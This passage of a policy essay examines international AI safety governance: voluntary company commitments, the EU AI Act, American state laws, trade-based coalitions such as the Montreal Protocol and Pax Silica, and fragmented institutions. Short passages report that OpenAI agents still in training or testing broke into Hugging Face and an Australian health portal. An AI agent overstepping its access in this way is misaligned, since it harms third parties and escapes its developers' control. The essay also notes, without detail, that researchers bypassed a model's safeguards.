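The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first 16 signatories. One of them, Zhipu (now Z.ai), is a Chinese company that signed although China's government joined neither of the Seoul texts. Days before the deadline, MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI had also joined. The table compares the list of 20 signatories with the frameworks the research group METR had found by December 2025.

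| Home of the company | Signed | Published a framework | Did not, or only in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | Inflection; IBM in part |
| China | 3 | 0 | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| Elsewhere | 6 | 3 | Mistral, the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute; Samsung in part |

Eleven companies had published frameworks by March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, although xAI's was still a draft, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Only Nvidia joined them over the next nine months. The summit deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish, but most of those that missed it had still not done so by the end of that period. Some of the twelve companies had policies before the Seoul commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first to September 2023, and OpenAI also adopted its own that year.

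The American companies published their safety frameworks even though the Trump administration refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, so their pledges evidently did not depend on Washington's support. But a government's absence cannot fully explain the lack of Chinese frameworks, because France's Mistral has not published one either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found none from Mistral or China's Z.ai in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

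Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only head of the nine companies in the index to sign an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The letter required nothing of Z.ai in the meantime, whereas a framework would have given outsiders commitments to hold the company to.

### Scoring the White House promises

Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, but other promises are much vaguer, such as those that 16 companies made to President Biden's White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company pays outsiders to report flaws. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers, using evidence that each company had made public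 by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for frontier developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

The companies did best on promises that suited them or required nothing of them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies got a perfect score because they made no models that produce either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share private information with the government.

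Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, with 11 scoring zero and an average of 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which does not fit its scores for individual companies.) This is worrying because a thief who has the weights can ignore every safeguard the developer built around them. But describing defences in detail would also help thieves, and Wang and colleagues had to score silence as failure, so some of the 11 may have better security than they disclose.

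The study does not show what the companies would have done without the commitments, because it scored only signatories and did not compare their practices before and after signing. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the early group's practices already fit the commitments better. They recommend that future signatories report what they changed as a result of signing, which would make it slightly easier to estimate what they would have done otherwise.

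### Promises made at home

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies also signed a set of safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They included Alibaba and DeepSeek, two important developers that had not signed the international commitments at Seoul. Neither company had published a framework for severe risks by June 2026.

The Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese companies' safety ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative. Rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, adjust their models where necessary and report to the authorities. The Chinese government can enforce these rules much more easily than anyone can enforce a pledge. But the rules are mainly meant to control information, and a company could obey them while selling a model that helps with biological weapons.

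The American government has also turned to promises from companies at home. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, as The Star reported. According to AP, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

All six had already signed the Seoul commitments. The auditor is the main addition, because in Seoul the companies agreed only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved. Two months is too short to judge the auditor's value, which will depend on who chooses the auditor and what happens after a bad report.

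### How EU law reaches foreign developers

A law can bind a company that has not agreed to it. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. These developers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties began on 2 August 2025.

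The European Commission also issued a voluntary code of practice that gives developers an agreed way to show they comply with the Act. Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

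Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have taken no public position. All four companies must still obey the Act for any model it covers, but they have to show in some other way that they comply.

For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, take a model off the EU market and impose fines. Developers have until August 2027 to make the models they released before August 2025 comply. It is unclear how much the Commission has used its powers in their first four months.

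These powers are strongest against companies with European offices and paying customers. The Commission would find it hard to collect a fine from a Chinese developer that has neither. It also cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Do signatories behave better?

For the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded nine companies. The highest possible score was 4.3. The table adds each company's position on the Seoul pledges and the EU code.

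| Company | Score | Seoul pledges | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Signed, framework published | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Signed, framework published | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Signed, framework published | Signed |
| Meta | 1.32 | Signed, framework published | Refused |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Signed, no framework | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Did not sign | No public position |
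| xAI | 0.65 | Signed, framework published | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Did not sign | No public position |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Signed, no framework | Signed |

The seven Seoul signatories score 1.45 on average, and the two other companies score 0.67. This is weak evidence that signing helps, partly because the index gives credit for signing both texts. Z.ai and Alibaba make a better comparison because both are Chinese and only Z.ai signed at Seoul. Their scores are almost identical. Mistral signed both texts and came last, below Alibaba and DeepSeek, which signed neither, though Mistral may have given the Commission unpublished documents.

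The grades depend mostly on what companies choose to disclose, and the institute acknowledges it has to assume their official reports are true. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. The institute also campaigns against superintelligence, although it left the grading to the panel.

Changes over time may be more informative than the ranking. As legal deadlines in the EU and the United States approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and even Meta, which had refused to sign the code, published fuller frameworks, either new or updated. This is consistent with law changing what companies write down, although more capable models would also have given them reasons to write more.

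The promises inside the frameworks became weaker even as the number of published frameworks steadily grew. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel called this "moving the goalposts". The reviewers also found that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

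We therefore know a fair amount about companies' policies but very little about whether they reduce risk. A framework reduces risk only if it leads a company to find a problem it would have missed, or to delay or protect a model it would otherwise have released as it was. Outsiders rarely see such decisions, and when they do, the company can say it would have acted the same way without the framework. The EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ calculations could eventually provide better evidence. If developers took much more care with models just above the threshold than with similar models just below it, the law would be the likely reason.

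### When European rules spread

The EU can change what happens outside Europe if companies find it easier to follow its rules everywhere. This is the Brussels effect, a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish this voluntary compliance by companies from cases in which other governments copy EU law. They give five conditions that make voluntary compliance more likely:

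- The EU market is large, and a few multinational companies dominate the industry.
- The EU rule is stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respects.
- Regulators can write workable rules and punish companies that break them.
- Customers do not desert the product when the rule makes it dearer or less useful.
- Making a separate version for Europe costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

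Suppose a company earns 20 units of profit in the EU and 80 elsewhere, and a new EU rule costs 3 to meet. If the company sells the compliant model everywhere, it loses another 2 because some foreign customers prefer the old one. If it keeps the old model for them, it instead spends another 6 on maintaining two versions. It earns 95 with one version, 91 with two and 80 if it leaves the EU, so it sells the compliant model everywhere.

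If a second version costs only 1 to maintain, the company earns 96 by making two versions, and the rule doesn't affect what it sells outside Europe. If meeting the rule costs 25 instead of 3, the company earns the most by leaving the European market.

Whether a European rule spreads therefore depends largely on the stage of development it affects. A company can add a warning label or block a feature for Europeans alone at almost no cost. A rule about training is much harder to confine to Europe, because the company would have to train a second model. Testing is similar, since the results apply to the model wherever the company sells it. The duties that matter most for severe risks are thus among the most likely to spread. Siegmann and Anderljung thought general-purpose models might show the effect for this reason, but they were writing about the Act's 2021 draft, which had no special rules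 for such models.

The evidence since then is limited. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's compliance framework describes a single procedure for reporting incidents under both EU and Californian law. The theory predicts this for a duty that is hard to split by country, but the single procedure is also partly due to California's law.

Some companies have held products back instead. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones that year and blamed competition law. Both decisions came before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, so they are better evidence of companies' willingness to withhold products than of the Act's effects. Withholding a model from Europe also does nothing for safety elsewhere,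 and it would not protect Europeans from a pathogen that someone used the model to design in another country.

The conditions fit large American companies fairly well but Chinese open-weight developers badly, because a developer that gives its model away and earns little in Europe has few sales there to lose. One poorly guarded model can be enough to help someone develop biological weapons, so for that risk, this gap could cancel much of the benefit of everyone else behaving better.

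Siegmann and Anderljung also thought that the American federal government was unlikely to copy EU law, but that some states might, notably California. California later passed a frontier AI law. Its legislators may have been copying the EU, or they may just have been worried about the same dangers. Siegmann and Anderljung admit that these two explanations are hard to separate.

### Work that never reaches a market

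Rules about products do little to regulate models that nobody sells. The AI Act excludes most research and testing before release, and largely leaves out models that a company uses only for its own work. A developer could use an unreleased model to write the code for its successor and have few duties under the Act, even if that were its riskiest activity that year. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health portal were also still in training or testing.

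The Act does not apply to military uses either. Until recently the companies' own policies were an important limit on those uses, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped their bans on military work between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic kept limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, the company refused and lost the contract. This is unusually good evidence of a company keeping its own rules at a financial cost and against its government's wishes.

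But a company that writes its own limits also interprets them, and those limits are hard to enforce when it cannot see what its customer is doing. After an attack in the American campaign against Iran reportedly killed about 120 children, Amodei faced questions about whether Anthropic's system had played a part. He said he did not know how the military had used it, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a person had made the final decision.

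### Laws in American states

Some American states have passed binding AI rules, while the federal government has preferred voluntary ones. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Biometric Update contrasts these duties with the federal process for frontier models, which is voluntary. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois also has a law.

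OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the state, unlike the EU, can regulate how they work as well as what they sell. The state's law requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which covers part of the gap in the European rules.

Incident reporting shows the difference between a pledge and a law. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and New York will give them 72 hours. Both states require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity.

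The state definitions are narrow, though. A critical safety incident means injury or death caused by theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly makes a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI told Australia about the breach of its health portal 30 days after discovering it. California's deadline would probably not have applied, because nobody was hurt and the agent does not seem to have deceived its developer. Even if it had applied, the report would have gone to officials in California, and Australia might still have had to wait to hear from OpenAI.

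## Can a coalition put pressure on the powers outside it?

Laws such as the EU's AI Act put pressure on foreign companies. A group of states can also put pressure on foreign governments by making it more expensive to stay outside an agreement than to join. The best-known treaty to do this is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. All 197 countries eventually joined it, according to Rooper (2024).

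### How the Montreal Protocol treated outsiders

The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. A 1997 OECD study notes that ozone-destroying chemicals do the same damage wherever they escape. If only some countries had stopped making them, producers could have moved to the others and exported CFCs back.

The treaty's trade rules were meant to prevent this. The original text, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, required each member to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members would then list products that contained the chemicals and ban imports of those from non-members too. Developing-country members also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members from 1993, and an amendment extended this to all members. In a study of these rules, Duncan Brack notes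 an exception for non-members that submitted data and that the members agreed were keeping to the treaty's limits, which could trade freely.

Such rules can change whether a government decides to join, as the earlier ten-state example of free riding shows. In that example, a state loses 2.5 units overall by joining. Suppose now that trade between any two states is worth 0.5 units to each, and that members stop trading with outsiders. If eight of the other nine states have joined, a state loses 4 units of trade by staying out. It loses only 3 by joining, the original 2.5 plus 0.5 from ending trade with the one remaining outsider, so it joins. But if only two others have joined, it loses 1 unit by staying out and 6 by joining, so it stays out.

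With these figures, a country gains from joining only when at least eight others have joined. If trade is more valuable, fewer are needed, but never fewer than five of the other nine, because a new member gives up its trade with every country still outside. A trade ban therefore works best for a group that already controls most of the market. The Montreal Protocol had such a group from the start, because it could not take effect until countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

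The prospect of substitutes for CFCs also helped. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell them, so a ban would create a market for its new products as well as destroy the old one. Producers in member countries had little reason to object to import bans on cheaper foreign CFCs, so the threat against outsiders was easy to believe.

Poorer countries had a good argument that richer ones had caused most of the damage. The treaty gave them more time to phase out the chemicals, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund helped them pay for the change, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had agreed on the fund. The trade restrictions were also in force by then, so it is hard to say whether the fund or the restrictions did more to bring the two countries in. Brack reports that some negotiators thought the restrictions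 were mainly meant to bring countries in, while others thought they were mainly meant to stop factories from moving.

### Climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar penalty to reduce greenhouse gas emissions in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of a club would agree on a minimum price for emitting a ton of carbon dioxide and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would apply regardless of a product's emissions, which makes it much easier to administer than a charge on the carbon in each product.

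Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, using carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10%. With no tariff, no region joined the club. At $12.50 and $25, a tariff of a few percent brought in all or nearly all regions. Higher carbon prices needed higher tariffs, and at $100 even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. A deeper commitment therefore needs a harsher penalty, much as Downs and his colleagues would expect.

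In Nordhaus's model of a climate club, members are willing to impose small tariffs on outsiders because the tariffs do members little harm and can even benefit them. That depends on outsiders not retaliating with their own tariffs. Nordhaus recognised this problem and wanted governments to change international trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. But outsiders would have to accept that change too, and sufficiently powerful ones could ignore it with little consequence.

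Retaliation is an even more serious problem for AI. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. Those countries were only applying their laws in their own markets. A coalition that imposed a general tariff on American goods until Washington accepted AI safety rules could expect a much stronger response.

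### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) explains how trade rules could support AI safety standards. It proposes an international organisation that would certify governments instead of companies. Inspectors would check whether a country had adopted the agreed standards and was enforcing them, and the country's own regulator would supervise the developers.

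Members would then pass laws banning imports of goods that uncertified countries had made with the help of AI, and banning sales to those countries of specialised chips and other supplies that AI developers need. A company that moved to an uncertified country to escape the rules would lose customers and supplies. The proposal borrows from civil aviation, in which an international organisation audits governments' safety oversight and countries can refuse flights from places with poor oversight. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a country could keep its certificate even if its military laboratories ignored the standards.

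The restriction on chips is the more practical of the two. A customs officer can recognise a chip but usually cannot tell whether an engineer used AI to design a car. Montreal Protocol members faced the same difficulty with goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as electronic circuits cleaned with CFCs. They considered banning imports of these goods but decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible. Governments can identify an AI service more easily than a product designed with AI, but an open-weight model can cross a border as an ordinary download.

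Certification also has to be believable when the country under review is powerful. If the organisation certified the United States because it could not do without American chips, other members would learn that the standards were negotiable. If it refused to certify the United States, members would have to decide whether to give up access to the world's most capable models.

### What could members withhold?

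A coalition without the United States or China still has many things that developers in those countries want. The table gives rough judgments of how much pressure each of these things could create.

| What members could withhold | Main holders | Pressure on the United States | Pressure on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | EU, UK, Japan, India | Strong on companies with large foreign sales | Weak on developers that give their models away |
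| Chip-making machines | Netherlands, Japan | Strong but slow | Strong, but largely in use already |
| Chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Very strong in principle, hard to use | Strong, but largely in use already |
| Energy and sites for data centres | Gulf, Nordic countries | Weak to moderate | Weak |
| Researchers | Many countries | Slow | Weak |
| Data | Many countries | Weak | Weak |

Chip-making machines look like the best way to apply pressure, because no other company makes anything comparable to ASML's most advanced models. These machines go almost exclusively to the United States and East Asia, and ASML makes only 1% of its revenue in Europe, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). A refusal to sell would therefore do enormous damage to one Dutch company, while everyone who wanted safer AI would benefit. Unless its partners shared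 the cost, the Netherlands would have strong reason to let another country go first.

A refusal would also take years to take full effect, because existing chips and factories would keep working. The United States could respond sooner. ASML's most advanced machines contain American-made parts, and the US government has long used its control over them to influence where the company sells. Congress is now adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. IO+ reports that the act, which the Netherlands and France oppose, would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing of a somewhat older type of machine for Chinese customers.

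Taiwan and South Korea would find it even harder to withhold chips from the United States, because both depend on it for military protection and much of Taiwan's economy depends on TSMC's American customers.

The allies can use export controls as a subtler form of pressure on the United States. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that no export control regime for frontier AI can be credible without countries such as Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. These countries could offer to enforce American restrictions on China in return for American safety rules. Threatening to stop enforcement would be riskier, because carrying out the threat would give China more computing power, and the United States might still refuse to regulate.

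The coalition's members have already used most of their leverage over China for another purpose. China cannot buy the best machines today, so it has nothing to lose if a coalition threatens to withhold them. The coalition would instead have to offer to sell China the machines if it accepted verified safety rules, and the United States would almost certainly try to prevent that.

Spain's Elcano Royal Institute argues in *Pax Silica* that Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy reduces its bargaining power, even though ASML gives it control of a bottleneck.

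### Should mid-sized states build their own frontier model?

Another way to gain influence is to own a frontier model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that "bridge powers" pool their resources to build one. These are mid-sized states with considerable talent, data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Without a joint project, they would have to either depend on American or Chinese models or use fewer of them and fall behind.

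According to the memo, the EU has only about 5% of the world's AI computing power. In its chart, the United States has the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips and the other six G7 countries together have 79,000, about a fourteenth as many. Abecassis and colleagues put more hope in researchers. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes anyone from Europe or India who has moved to California, so it is a better guide to how many might be persuaded to leave American laboratories than to how many are already available. Governments cannot order these researchers home, but they can try to attract them with good salaries and an interesting project.

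The cost is the most obvious objection. The memo projects these costs by extending past growth rates:

| Year | One leading training run | One leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

Ten countries could share a $20.6 billion cluster for about $2 billion each, but a leading laboratory may have to pay for several clusters and training runs a year, as well as many failed experiments. The memo's notes also quote much higher forecasts. Amodei expected single training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028. If Aschenbrenner is right, each of the ten countries would have to pay at least $10 billion for one cluster. On the memo's projection, the EU's commitments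 of a little over €20 billion would pay for roughly one cluster in 2028, while American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier while spending much less. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to have a good model of one's own, but less convincing if the aim is to keep up with the leaders, because both companies used methods that others had already shown to work. Adopting an open-weight model would be much cheaper, and the memo accepts that this may be adequate for many commercial purposes. But it objects that licences can restrict military and other uses, and that governments may stop developers from releasing their best models once these become dangerous enough.

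The project would also need American chips. According to the memo's notes, access to computing power means, in practice, access to "U.S.-produced GPUs", the processors that run AI models. So although the project is meant to end dependence on the United States, it would first need US export licences.

*Access is Not Safety* (August 2026), by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, two researchers in Sweden, makes a similar case. It is not an independent endorsement, because Hatz co-wrote the Oxford memo and Andersson Lipcsey had commented on it. They put Europe's operational AI computing power at about a tenth of that of the United States and expect a large gap to remain through 2030. Their main new argument is that developers can increasingly spread one training run over data centres in several countries. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity, for example, while other countries contributed more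 chips. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the newest techniques for doing this work at the scale of the largest models.

Even a successful project might make the world less safe, because it would add a competitor to the race. *Racing to the Precipice* models a case in which no team knows its own or others' skill and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Adding a third team then raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. The model assumes that the newcomer neglects safety as the other teams do. If the newcomer is careful and the developers' risks are independent, the effect is smaller. For example, two developers with a 10% risk each have a combined risk of 19%, and adding a third with a 2% risk raises it to 20.6%.

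The careful newcomer would still have to make the others safer to justify its existence, but only slightly. If its example or its government's new bargaining power cut each of the other two risks from 10% to 9%, the total would fall slightly below 19%. Abecassis and colleagues hope that competition for researchers who want to work responsibly would have this effect. But they also say that the partnership would strengthen its members' armed forces and economies, and a government that pays for those benefits may not accept a long delay for safety. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that such a project would not be "safety-leaning by default".

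The case for the project therefore depends heavily on what its members agree before they build anything. A partnership that published its safety research and let outsiders decide whether a model was ready could plausibly claim to reduce the danger, but one that promised only to catch up would probably increase it.

### Eighteen days without Claude

The American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for 18 days in June 2026 showed European governments how dependent they already were on American AI. On 2 June, Anthropic had opened Project Glasswing to Europe. The project gives selected organisations access to Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable cyber model, so that they can find flaws in important software before attackers do. The EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO were among the new users.

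The US Commerce Department issued its order ten days later, after researchers had bypassed the safeguards on the less powerful Fable 5. The department did not publish the order, but according to Anthropic it barred foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. The German Marshall Fund reports that more than 100 American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking the department to lift the order. It also reports that Anthropic tested other models and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration attack. If so, the order did little to keep the technique from anyone, although Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding. On 30 June a limited group regained access to Mythos 5, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

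The United States was not trying to change European policy, but a future government could easily use the same power to do so. That power would work much faster than Europe's best means of pressure, because European users lost access almost at once, while an American chip company would hardly notice missing machines for months.

Cutting off customers also gives them a reason to switch suppliers. The German Marshall Fund says that Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. It also notes that the French and German domestic intelligence services have replaced the American software company Palantir, though their decisions may have had little to do with Anthropic. If other customers switch too, the United States will have less leverage next time. A safety coalition would also lose leverage if withholding its chipmaking machines to apply pressure encouraged others to build their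 own.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, led by the United States, is the coalition that includes most of the important suppliers. The US government launched it in December 2025 to secure the supplies needed to build AI. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean notes that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, but he considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

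On 15 November 2026 some of the coalition's members signed the San Francisco Declaration. The State Department's announcement, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), names ten governments: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) refers to only nine. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), but it is unclear whether they did. The Commission had earlier expressed reservations about vague definitions and the EU's freedom to make its own rules, according to the Italian outlet Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*.

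The declaration promises to protect sensitive technology whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage, and the infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, such as ports, power and communications. It uses the American term "super intelligence" throughout, with a footnote saying that for some participants this means artificial intelligence. It proposes five working groups.

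The declaration does not require any government or company to test a model, report an incident or limit what it trains. Its closest provisions are a reference to the risks of "unauthorized transfer or misuse" of technology and a proposed working group on security and resilience. Keeping models and chips away from thieves would reduce some dangers, particularly if the thieves were terrorists. But the declaration would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was using its own models on its own authority. The declaration is a security agreement among suppliers and should not count as an AI safety commitment.

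The declaration does not mention China, but China saw itself as the target. The next day, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed "small circles", according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026). *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, added that excluding China would raise costs and slow development, and that American export controls had already helped Chinese chipmakers grow.

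The warning about Chinese chipmakers is worth taking seriously, since an outsider that expects permanent exclusion will invest in becoming self-sufficient. The complaint about closed circles is weaker, because China restricts exports of its own rare earths. A difference between Pax Silica and the Montreal Protocol matters more for safety. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol could escape its trade restrictions by meeting the same limits as members, but the San Francisco Declaration sets no safety standard that China could meet to be admitted. It therefore gives China no reason to make its models safer.

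Several governments belong to both groups. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration two months after supporting mandatory testing in the Call for Control. Finland and Norway, which launched that call, are also members of Pax Silica, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). These governments could propose that members sell advanced chips only to countries that test frontier models and report serious incidents. At a G7 meeting in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked for a similar American-led coalition, with binding safety standards and chip controls that exclude adversaries.

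Such a rule would have to apply to the United States too, or it would be another export control. The current US government is unlikely to accept being bound by it. In the same month, it persuaded nearly three dozen countries to sign a Pax Silica statement that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

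## Do many separate agreements help or hurt?

Before Pax Silica began, Geith and colleagues had already coded more than a hundred institutions involved in governing AI, according to Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. Nobody planned the whole arrangement. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out that the legal scholar Matthijs Maas wrote a 600-page book on the architectures of global AI governance without mentioning an architect.

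Because there are so many bodies, the United States and China can each refuse to join some and still belong to others. This might keep both involved in safety work, or it might make the stricter bodies easier to avoid.

### What the main bodies do

| Body | Main work | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Reviews evidence on civilian AI | Voted against its list of members | Did not vote against |
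| UN Global Dialogue | Regular talks among governments | UN member | UN member |
| G7 Hiroshima process, with the OECD | Collects developers' reports on their own practices | Yes | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Joint tests and shared testing methods | Yes | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Legal duties on human rights and democracy | Signed, not ratified | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Planned cooperation, mainly on development | No | Founder |

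The UN panel's 40 experts come from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). They supply evidence for the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss policy. The Dialogue first met for two days in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Its main product so far is an 18-page summary by its two chairs, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

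The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. In early 2025, the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, began collecting developers' answers to questions about the code. By the time the OECD analysed the answers that September, twenty organisations had responded, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but none of the large Chinese developers. The answers make it easier to compare how companies say they assess risks, but they are self-reported and don't show whether the exercise made anyone more careful.

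The UN is the only one of these forums that both leading powers belong to. Countries can still endorse ideas that come from outside forums. China is not in the OECD, for example, but in 2019 it endorsed G20 principles on AI that drew on the OECD's.

### One body or several?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international agreements to compare a single AI organisation with several. A central body could have more influence over powerful states. It could also save governments from having to fund many organisations, attend their meetings and reconcile their work, which is hardest for poor countries with few diplomats. And it could prevent forum shopping, in which a state takes an issue to whichever body suits it best.

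However, a large organisation may be slow to create and hard to change, and it may have to weaken its rules to attract members. Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties negotiated by more countries had weaker results, which is consistent with this worry. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that much depends on the design, and that getting stuck with a bad central body could be worse than fragmentation.

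Robert Keohane and David Victor (2011) were more positive about having several bodies for climate policy. They used the term "regime complex" for a loosely linked set of agreements with none in charge of the others. Governments wanted different things and could not be sure which measures would work. With separate agreements, they could make progress wherever they were ready and change one agreement without reopening the rest. Keohane and Victor did not think these benefits were automatic, because badly matched agreements can get in each other's way.

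States' interests differ over AI as they do over climate change, and the uncertainty is even greater. But cuts in emissions add up wherever they happen, while safeguards in ten states may do little to stop a terrorist who can use a model from an eleventh. The case for separate agreements is therefore weaker for preventing AI from helping with biological weapons than for limiting climate change.

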